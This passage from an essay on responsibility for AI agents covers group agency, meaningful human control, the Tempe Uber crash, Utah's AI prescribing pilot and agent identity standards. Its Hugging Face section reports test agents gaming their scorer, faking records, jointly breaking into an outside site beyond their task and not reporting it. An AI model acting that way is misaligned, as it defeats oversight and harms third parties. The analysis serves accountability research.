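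An organisation might also object that the model leaves some people out. The director who approved the medical system may not belong to the loop, in which case she has no share of the responsibility under the model, although she could have refused to set the loop up. Even an organisation that accepts every requirement could avoid the problem by reducing the agents' autonomy or by breaking the loop, for example by preventing agents from adapting to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. Tibebu and Shemtaga recommend both.

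### Questions for an investigator

An investigator can look for the responsible people by asking four questions in order:

1. **Who chose to deploy the system, and with what powers?** Somebody nearly always did, even if it takes work to find out who. Include anyone who later gave it wider access.
2. **Who could have foreseen this kind of harm?** Ask about the kind of harm and not the exact act, and count what people would have learned from reasonable tests.
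3. **Who could have prevented it at a reasonable cost?** Someone who saw the danger but had no power to stop it may still have had a duty to warn others.
4. **Who had accepted the role of answering for the system?** That person owes an explanation and an effort to put things right, even if nobody was at fault. If nobody accepted the role, it should normally fall to whoever chose to deploy the system, since they could have appointed someone.

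A person is culpable if they could have foreseen and prevented the harm and had no good reason for failing to do so. If there is no such person, perhaps no one is to blame, but the victim can still approach the person identified by answering the fourth question.

MJ Rathbun's operator would do badly on these questions even if the anonymous statement is true and nobody ordered the attack on Shambaugh. The operator chose to deploy the agent and let it publish blog posts without review. An agent told to stand its ground and blog frequently could obviously publish something false or offensive about a real person, even though nobody had seen an attack quite like this one before. The operator could have prevented that by reading each post before it appeared. As for accepting the role, the operator had mostly left the agent to answer for itself.

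## Handling acts that belong to the group and to no single member

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge for Dover with its bow doors open and capsized, killing almost 200 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company that ran the ferry, but the law never held any individual responsible in proportion to the harm. List (2019) uses the case in *Group Responsibility* to ask whether the company itself could be to blame, in addition to the people in it. The same question arises for companies that run AI agents, and for crowds of agents that act together without anyone asking them to.

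### Goals that no participant holds

A system can reliably produce a result that none of its members is aiming for. eBay's auctions, for example, sell each item to the person willing to pay the most, although every bidder is only trying to get a bargain. *The social turn of artificial intelligence* (Cristianini, Scantamburlo and Ladyman, 2021) compares this to Adam Smith's "invisible hand", which guides a market while buyers and sellers pursue their own interests.

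An auction produces a group outcome through incentives, and a recommender system does so mainly through feedback. YouTube records which videos a viewer clicks on, which she ignores and how long she watches. It uses this record to choose what to offer her and others next, and their choices update the record again. The system as a whole moves towards more viewing time and more advertising revenue, and no viewer can control it.

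Cristianini and colleagues call an autonomous system goal-driven if we can model it as choosing actions for their expected results and it does better than chance at reaching some outcome. They also adopt the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's slogan, "the purpose of a system is what it does". The slogan is a good answer to a company that defends a harmful website by quoting its mission statement. Taken literally, though, it also counts unintended effects as purposes, such as the traffic jams a motorway may produce every weekday.

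A better test is whether the system changes its behaviour when something blocks the outcome. If viewers tire of cookery videos, the recommender offers them something else. If bidders secretly agree to keep prices low, the auction keeps the same rules until somebody rewrites them. By this test, the recommender has a goal of its own in a modest sense, while the auction has only a stable outcome that its designers wanted.

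A company also chose the recommender's goal of maximising viewing time, so people harmed by the pursuit of that goal know whom to ask about it. Unwanted side effects are harder to deal with. Cristianini and colleagues mention echo chambers and price inflation, and point out that nobody has a general method for turning a desired result into incentives for participants. The managers of a social network may want less outrageous content and not know how to get it, but once they can see the problem, they are choosing to run the system with it.

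### When a group can be responsible

List's conditions build on those in *Group Agency*, a 2011 book he wrote with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A group is an agent if it has beliefs about how things are, has goals, and can act on its beliefs to pursue those goals. List accepts that even a thermostat counts as an agent on these terms. A group is fit to be held responsible only if it also meets the three conditions that List applies to AI systems: moral judgement that guides what it does, access to the relevant information, and control over its choices.

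A company can meet all three. Its board can ask whether a plan is safe, order a report and choose a different plan. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations to show that they have such procedures before they receive a licence. If the ferry company had none, it should not have been allowed to run ferries.

Many groups are not agents in their own right. List imagines a freak stampede in a town centre, where pedestrians injure one another although nobody did anything wrong. The crowd has no beliefs or goals of its own, so there is no group to blame. People who carry a sofa downstairs together share a plan, but each of them remains a separate agent. List counts a group as an agent if we need to treat it as one to explain what it does, as economists do with firms. According to *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, members can disagree deeply about the group's direction,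 as long as we still need to treat the group as an agent to explain its behaviour.

List also warns against concluding that a group is responsible for a disaster just because it would be unwelcome if nobody were.

### A decision most members reject

The best evidence that a group can have judgements of its own comes from a voting problem called the discursive dilemma. Suppose the coffee-machine shop appoints three employees to rule on complaints about its AI agent. The shop pays compensation if the agent's message promised a refund and the customer relied on it. In one case the agent wrote "we'll make this right", and the customer then bought another machine. Ben thinks the customer would have bought it anyway, and Carla thinks the message was too vague to be a promise.

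| | Was it a promise? | Did he rely on it? | Should the shop pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the panel votes on the first two questions and then applies the rule, the shop pays, although two of the three members think it shouldn't. If they vote only on payment, the shop refuses, but it cannot give the customer a coherent reason, because a majority accepts both of the facts that entitle him to the money. List gives a version with three questions instead of two, in which the group reaches a verdict that every member rejects. More generally, a group that wants consistent judgements on connected questions cannot always follow the majority on each one.

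List concludes that we cannot always divide a group's responsibility among its members. The example only partly supports this. A spreadsheet could count the votes and apply the rule, and nobody would blame the spreadsheet. Ana, Ben and Carla could also have objected to the procedure, or asked for a second look when it gave an answer most of them thought wrong. The example does show that a judgement can belong to a group, but the group must also be able to reconsider its judgement to deserve blame.

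Members can still be to blame when the group is. List expects some individuals to be responsible for their own part if they knowingly and voluntarily carried out the group's decisions, authorised them or designed the procedure for making them. The shop could therefore be at fault for a bad complaints procedure, and the manager for ignoring Monday's log.

### Companies with AI agents inside them

If the shop gave Carla's seat to an AI system, the voting problem would be the same, and the director could still review the result. A company that uses AI agents can therefore meet List's conditions as long as it can judge what they do and change it. But each agent could make that harder. The company may lack the information it needs if agents both answer the complaints and write the reports on those complaints, and it may lack control if agents act faster than anybody can check.

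The case is less clear for a company in which AI systems make nearly all the decisions. Whether such a company can make moral judgements may depend on whether the AI systems can. Philosophers are still debating this, and a 2025 University of Oxford workshop, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, opened with David Storrs-Fox's talk "Can a Mixed Human-AI Group Agent be Blameworthy?" If such a group cannot be blameworthy, the people who handed over the decisions could still be to blame for authorising or designing the arrangement.

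A company could also agree to take responsibility for what its AI systems do. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that such an agreement can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible. This is a fair point about blame, but the agreement may be enough for a customer who only wants a refund.

### Responsibility across a whole network

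Some harm comes from acts that are each harmless, in a network too loose to count as a group agent. *Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) proposes a way to assign responsibility for the moral effects of such acts. In earlier work, Floridi borrowed the phrase "invisible hand" for the way local interactions among people and machines can have large-scale moral effects.

His argument begins with intentions. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and the two acts together cause harm, it does not follow that either of them meant the harm. A theory that only examines intentions will therefore find nothing to assess. Floridi starts instead from whoever or whatever suffered the harm, and works backwards:

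1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people, programs and mixed teams that caused it.
3. Treat every member of the network as fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome, for example through laws or incentives, and repeat until the result is acceptable.

The third step resembles back-propagation, which trains neural networks by passing the output error back through the network to adjust its connections. It also resembles strict liability, because nobody has to prove fault. A member can escape responsibility by showing that it was not involved. Floridi hopes that if everyone knows the rule in advance, members will restrain themselves and one another, and so may prevent the harm.

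He illustrates the proposal with two Dutch Supreme Court cases. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held each of three cyclists entirely responsible for riding abreast, including the two who had been there first, because any of them could easily have corrected it. In a 1931 case, four boats were moored side by side where the law allowed three. The court held only the fourth responsible, because correcting the situation would have been much harder for the others.

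The obvious objection to Floridi's rule is that it separates responsibility from fault, whereas the usual view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, ties moral responsibility to voluntary actions. Under the rule, someone who did nothing wrong and could not have prevented the harm may be fully responsible for it. Floridi accepts that this is unfair in tragic cases. He replies that in other cases people who know the rule can adapt to it, and that its aim is to prevent harm, not to punish anyone.

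This reply works only if responsibility here means a duty to help put things right, but Floridi also says that the members can be blamed. The Dutch cases do not support blame without fault either. In both, the court asked who could easily have corrected the situation, which is a question about control. The cyclists had control, and the first three boats had much less. Floridi suggests that responsibility could sometimes be proportional to a member's ability to avoid the harm, which brings his proposal much closer to the ordinary view.

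The rule could also make people too cautious. Floridi thinks some cyclists might never ride in pairs, in case a third joined them, and people might abandon useful projects. He suggests that incentives or something like insurance could help.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but some found they could leave messages in a shared internal store of software packages. One agent's request for help there grew into a message board.

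The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data, and gained access to private records. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

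OpenAI's instructions allowed the agents to use only the specified weakness. But the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags. They held off submitting them because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI used no such check, but the agents spent days trying to get past one, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

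METR inferred this motive from the agents' written reasoning. It had AI systems classify 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and allowed each agent several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
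| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer in around 60% of cases and solutions or records in roughly 30%, but METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

The agents were organised to some extent. During its active periods, one of them sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board, though others led the attack itself. Agents developed rules for putting work on hold and for vetoing one another's plans. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so the others could learn something. When one agent asked whether it should email a real person for access to data, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first complied. The rules worked less well when another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead.

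Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found one agent that refused to take part and between three and six that considered reporting what they had seen to a human or anyone else outside, but none reported it.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining a period that OpenAI had defined, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. They had too many transcripts to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, and coordination is a large part of the evidence that the board was a group agent.

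### Who attacked Hugging Face?

How the agents responded to obstacles is a better guide to the board's purpose than what the board did, which was to break into Hugging Face. The agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer. They worked on replacing the practice programs, faking the records of their actions and tampering with the scoring, though METR saw no sign that they had found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July. The board did pursue a goal, but most of the agents in the attack seem to have shared it, so this was not a case of a group goal that no participant held.

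There is a case for treating the board as an agent on List's definition. It had a goal and the means to act, and a shared false belief about the scorer explains much of what hundreds of agents did. But it may be enough that many copies of the same model had the same problem and were inclined to help one another. A researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that explains the attack, it was a joint action by many agents, like carrying the sofa, and we don't need to count the board as a further agent.

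Even if the board was an agent, it was a poor candidate for blame. The veto on the email looks like a moral judgement that guided what an agent did, but the board had no reliable way to make such judgements, and the same agents continued the break-in. It also had no assets and no members with a stake in its future. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the board shut them down.

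OpenAI is a much better candidate. It is an organised company with people who can judge its plans, so it can meet List's conditions. There is no sign that it decided to attack Hugging Face, so the attack was not its own act in the way a decision by its directors would be. But it did decide to run the tests with filters against hacking switched off. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

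OpenAI also had some warning. On 4 July, heavy use by agents had caused an outage in the same software store. OpenAI paused some of its tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the store. It approved a restart on 7 July. METR did not assess whether these precautions were adequate. An investigator looking for fault should start by asking who approved the restart and what they knew about the agents' behaviour.

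Floridi's rule would spread responsibility much further. The network that caused the break-in includes the agents, OpenAI's staff, the people who wrote a test with impossible tasks, and whoever left working Hugging Face passwords exposed on the internet. It arguably includes Hugging Face too, since the agents got in through weaknesses in its systems. The rule exempts members that were not involved, but it needs a better exception if it makes the victim fully responsible by default. The Dutch court asked who could most easily have corrected the situation, which is a more sensible test and again points to OpenAI. The company says that it deactivated the research model after the incident. This dealt with about 95% of the attackers, because they were all copies of that model.

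Floridi's hope that members of a network will restrain one another is still worth pursuing with AI agents. On the board, some of the agents that thought about reporting the attack decided it was not their job, and others saw no way to reach a person and did not look for a way. Developers could tell agents in advance that reporting is part of their job and give them a way to do it.

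## Keeping people in control while an AI system acts

If the coffee-machine shop's manager had switched on the refund setting, an employee would have had to approve each of the agent's promises. That would have helped only if the employee read them. Someone who clicks "approve" fifty times a day without looking can stop the agent but does not control it.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep such control but few could define it. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a definition and argues that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because she may influence only an unimportant part of the process, or know too little to do more than press a button when a light comes on.

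The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argue that a person controls her actions only if the process by which she decides responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose phobia keeps him indoors when a neighbour needs rescuing fails the first condition, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both conditions to a larger process that includes machines.

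Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either were different. They illustrate the condition with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background. Because it tracked the snow rather than the animal, it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

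The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably blame her for those effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that there is a responsibility gap in this case because nobody meets both requirements.

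Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. A commander could in principle control a weapon by deciding carefully where to send it, although they doubt that current training prepares commanders to do this. Control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, they count the weapon as under her control, which is why she is culpable.

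Whoever applies the definition must decide whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio develop the tracking condition for cars that software drives part of the time. A car like this may respond perfectly to immediate reasons, such as a pedestrian ahead, and still ignore the driver's wider plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

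### Questions to ask about a deployment

A deployer can test for tracking by changing one thing at a time. The shop could send its agent two messages that differ only in whether the customer has used the machine, and the agent's answer should change. If the messages differ only in how angry the customer sounds, the refund decision should stay the same.

The two conditions suggest these questions:

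- Whose reasons should the system respond to, and who decided that?
- Does its behaviour change when a relevant rule or fact changes, and only then?
- Where does it stop responding properly, and can we keep it out of those situations? A self-driving car that copes badly with cyclists could have a separate lane.
- Which person understands what it can do and how it fails?
- Does that person also expect to answer for it?
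- Does she have the time, information and authority to step in?

The shop's agent failed the second question because it promised refunds that the rules forbade. The manager did better on tracing, since she had seen the danger in Monday's log and it was her job to supervise the agent. She could therefore be blamed for the promises, but the shop still lacked control over the agent.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also think that users have a duty to check in advance whether a system will let them do what they ought to do. For example, a pilot should find out before take-off how to override the collision-avoidance system. Designers have a duty to make such checks possible, and if they fail, they may be responsible for an accident instead of the pilot.

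### From operator to observer

How much a person can know about what an AI agent does, and how much of it she can stop, depends on the role the software gives her. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles for the user of an agent. Their "operator" is a user who directs the agent closely, not the person who sets it up. The table combines their descriptions with the summaries in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The last two columns show what each role implies.

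| User's role | Who does what | What the user can know | What the user can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | The steps she asks for | Any step, by not asking for it |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Progress, through a shared view of the work | Any part, by editing it or taking over |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The plan, as far as its questions reveal it | A plan she dislikes, if the agent asks about it |
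| Approver | The agent works alone until it fails, needs approval or reaches a high-risk step | What the approval requests contain | Actions that trigger a request |
| Observer | The agent plans and does everything | What the activity logs record | Everything at once, with an emergency off switch |

The conditions under which an agent must ask for approval matter more than the approver's title. An agent that asks for help only when it is stuck would never have asked about the coffee machine, because promising a refund is easy. The shop needed a rule based on risk, such as requiring approval for any promise to pay money.

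An observer who uses an agent's off switch may leave a task half done. If she uses it while the agent is moving customer records from one database to another, some records may end up in both and others in neither. One open question that Feng and colleagues list is what happens after someone uses the switch. A deployer should answer it before giving an agent important work.

One person can hold several of these roles at once. The shop's manager might let the agent answer questions about delivery times on its own, but approve every refund herself.

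### What users do with the power to approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some evidence of how people use these powers with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which can ask permission before it acts. New users let it run without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretch of work after each user message), compared with 5% for new users. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

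These figures suggest that many people stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. That can be sensible, since a programmer who interrupts at the right moment may exercise more control than one who approves everything. But people who trust the agent are probably more likely to keep using it, so experience may not have caused the change. Programmers can also run tests and undo many mistakes, which a customer service manager often cannot do.

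In March 2026 Anthropic also reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests for permission. That rate could be appropriate or alarming, depending on how many of the requests were harmless. To tell which, we need to know how often users approve a request they should refuse. Airports face the same problem with luggage screeners, who rarely see a real weapon, so some airports add images of weapons to X-ray pictures to check that screeners are paying attention. An organisation could similarly put requests with known errors into its approval queue, as long as approving one has no effect.

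People who check an AI system's output can still defer to it too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias. People accept a wrong suggestion from an automated system, or miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after giving them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% when the suggestion was right to 46% when it was wrong.

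Feng and colleagues ask how designers can prevent "meaningless approvals". One way is to request approval less often, and only for actions that matter. Another is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, which takes more time but makes it harder for them to simply agree.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Software was driving the car, and Rafaela Vasquez, a test operator employed to watch the road and take over if necessary, was in the driver's seat.

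In a 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded the record of her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had also made no allowance for pedestrians who crossed the road outside a crossing. The software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second in such emergencies, to prevent hard braking at false alarms, so the warning sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

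Vasquez had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. The Board found a television programme was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to it and was reading work messages on another device. The Board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Several of Uber's decisions had made it more important for Vasquez to watch the road, but less likely that she would. The company had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely reviewed the footage. The Board named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's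 weak oversight of such tests, and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within days. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was the only person to face criminal charges. A grand jury charged her with negligent homicide in August 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

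In this kind of arrangement, the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for what it does, even if she barely controlled it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares her to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. By taking the blame, she protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on how years of automation had left them with little practice. Elish's evidence consists of case histories, and finding out how widespread the pattern is requires experiments on blame.

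The Tempe crash only partly fits her description. Vasquez had a working brake and a clear duty to watch the road, so she bore some of the blame. But people find it very hard to stay alert for hours while a machine does nearly everything correctly, and Uber relied on her to do so after removing her colleague and the car's emergency braking. She could have prevented this crash, but Uber's managers and engineers could have made all its test cars safer, and the punishments did not reflect that difference in control.

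Before an organisation gives a supervisor the job, it should work out what she can realistically do if it wants to avoid creating a moral crumple zone. If she would have to notice a rare failure within a few seconds after hours of boredom, she needs a partner, an earlier warning or an automatic brake, rather than just a clause in her contract requiring her to pay attention.

### Utah's pilot for acne prescriptions

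Utah is testing a way to reduce human review in steps. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that on 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Adults answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from treatment pathways approved in advance and cannot prescribe oral medicines.

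ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a human |

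Other accounts differ on details. ASCO AI in Oncology reports daily reviews in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. KSL quotes the company's medical adviser as saying the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, which would take it to about the 600th.

The two stages last at least four and eight weeks, respectively. To move on, the system must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a missed benchmark stops the advance rather than delaying it. The office also writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by passing fewer cases to a human. These are good rules because they reduce supervision based on evidence rather than time alone.

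The evidence will be limited, though. Suppose each patient gets one prescription, errors occur independently, and physicians recognise every error they review. If they find no errors of a certain kind in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3%, since at that rate 100 prescriptions in a row would be free of such errors about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 500 prescriptions without such an error, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of 0.6%. A serious reaction that affected one patient in 1,000 would have a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500 patients.

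A system can also pass the 95% benchmark when its long-run agreement rate is below 95%, or fail when it is above. Suppose the system passes the first stage if physicians disagree with no more than five of its 100 prescriptions. A system with a long-run disagreement rate of 8% would have an 18% chance of passing. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier cases, but a system with a long-run agreement rate of exactly 96% would have a 21% chance of failing.

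An overall error rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is high. If ten of the first 100 patients had very dark skin and the system made no errors with them, its error rate for such patients could still be as high as 26%. Utah has already dealt with a similar problem in a separate pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. Doctronic could originally move to its second phase after filling 250 prescriptions in total, but the state now requires 250 for each group of medicines.

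In the second stage, a physician may find an error only after the patient has started treatment. If 400 patients arrived evenly over eight weeks and the physician reviewed cases once a week, a new software fault could affect the treatment of up to 50 patients before the next review.

The third stage could miss more. Suppose Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviewed a random 10% of them. If the first two stages took the minimum time, the third would last about nine months:

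| True error rate | Wrong prescriptions in nine months | Chance that one month's sample contains none | Chance that all nine samples contain none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 35% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3% | 27 | 73% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 90% | 39% |

If the physician recognised only half of the errors she saw, the chance of missing a 1% error rate for a whole month would rise from 35% to about 60%. Weekly samples with the same total would be no more likely to contain an error, but the physician could find it sooner. Patients also have weekly check-ins and can message a physician at any time, so the sample matters most for mistakes they would not notice, such as confusing acne with a similar-looking skin condition that needs a different treatment.

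Physicians' agreement with the AI is also an imperfect measure of whether the system is right. In the renewal pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that reviewers agreed with that system about as often as with one another, so some disagreements are probably differences of opinion between competent doctors. If automation bias leads two physicians to accept the same wrong suggestion, their mistake will count as agreement. The comparison would be more informative if one of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

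The pilot could also create a moral crumple zone. The Utah office requires every prescription to go out under an overseeing physician's licence, including many in the third stage that no physician will have read. This is fair only if the physician can stop the system or change its rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) makes Nolla "fully responsible" for proper monitoring, which should make it harder for the company to leave everything to the physician. The state's Medical Board has raised concerns about supervision in the prescribing pilots, and the office says it has met with the board to work through them.

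### Setting limits before an agent acts

Reviewing decisions one at a time works for acne prescriptions because each prescription is separate. But many agents take hundreds of small actions that do harm only in combination. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, such as a slot that is already full. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals go to students, and the leader considers it her duty to mentor them. Requiring her to approve each refusal would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and a monthly report would reveal the pattern only after the students had gone without help.

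Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. The agenda sets out the purposes of the work, the limits of the agent's authority, the wider considerations it should weigh when no rule settles a case, and the conditions under which it must hand over to a human. A research leader, for example, could write that supervising students takes priority over talking to journalists, and that the agent must ask her before refusing the same student twice. She would then inspect what the agent had done, revise the agenda and repeat the process.

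This applies the tracking condition in practice, because the agenda states the reasons the agent should respond to. It also has people think when they have time to. MJ Rathbun's operator did nearly the opposite by telling the agent to respond to comments without asking.

An agenda works only if something makes the agent follow it, so Baum and colleagues combine it with training, restrictions on the tools the agent can use, and outside monitors that stop the agent or call a human. The break-in at Hugging Face shows why instructions alone are not enough, since many of the agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task and carried on anyway. Utah's restriction to approved treatments is stronger than an instruction because it limits what the system can prescribe, whatever its software recommends.

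The proposal is a philosophical argument and does not test whether people write good agendas or inspect the results carefully. People could come to inspect results out of habit, just as they can give approval out of habit. Baum and colleagues recognise that agendas will be incomplete and so want people to keep revising them, but the first harmful pattern may still surprise them. They hold that the person in charge must answer for such harm even if she is not at fault, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. Answering for it would not by itself make her culpable, just as a director is not culpable merely because she takes responsibility for her company's agents.

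People still need an off switch even when they anticipate problems, and an off switch works only if the agent does not resist it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own AI models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the draft ranks human control above finishing a task and requires models to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training but plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a rule would preserve a supervisor's power to stop a model, but she would still need to notice that something was wrong, just as Vasquez needed to even though her car's brake worked.

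## Tracing an action to its contributors and dividing responsibility

When supervision fails, nobody can divide responsibility sensibly until an investigator has worked out which agent acted, who authorised it and who else contributed. MJ Rathbun's operator could stay anonymous because nothing public connected the agent's account to a person, and Shambaugh had to estimate from the agent's activity whether somebody had ordered the attack.

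### Identifiers, delegation records and logs

The investigator needs an identifier for the agent, proof of what authority somebody gave it, and a log of what it did.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an identifier for each instance of an agent, meaning one running copy with its own user, tools and history. The model's name can't distinguish these instances, since thousands of people may run the same model for different purposes. The identifier could also connect an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which would help if the agent split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. An investigator can't reliably follow an agent from site to site using IP addresses or login tokens, because several people can share an IP address and a login token normally works with only one service.

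Linking the agent to a person or company is a separate step, which Chan and colleagues call identity binding. They compare it to the number plates and registers that connect cars with drivers. The person identified need not bear all the responsibility, because the user's employer, or a manager who reviewed the agent's work, may share it.

An identifier can also carry certificates, such as one stating that somebody regularly reviews what the agent does. A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues describe a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and cite evidence that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one.

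For proof of authority, South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose three tokens, which are small signed files that a service can verify:

- A user token identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- An agent token identifies the agent and may describe what it can and cannot do.
- A delegation token, which the user signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

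The proposal builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let people log in to other sites with a Google account or give a calendar app access to an airline booking. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a review of such standards, OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that authority passes only once, from the user to one program. But an agent may need a new permission while its user is asleep, or hand part of its work to another agent. If it reuses its user's own token instead, the log will record its actions as the user's. The review found no widely deployed token that carries a verifiable chain of delegation.

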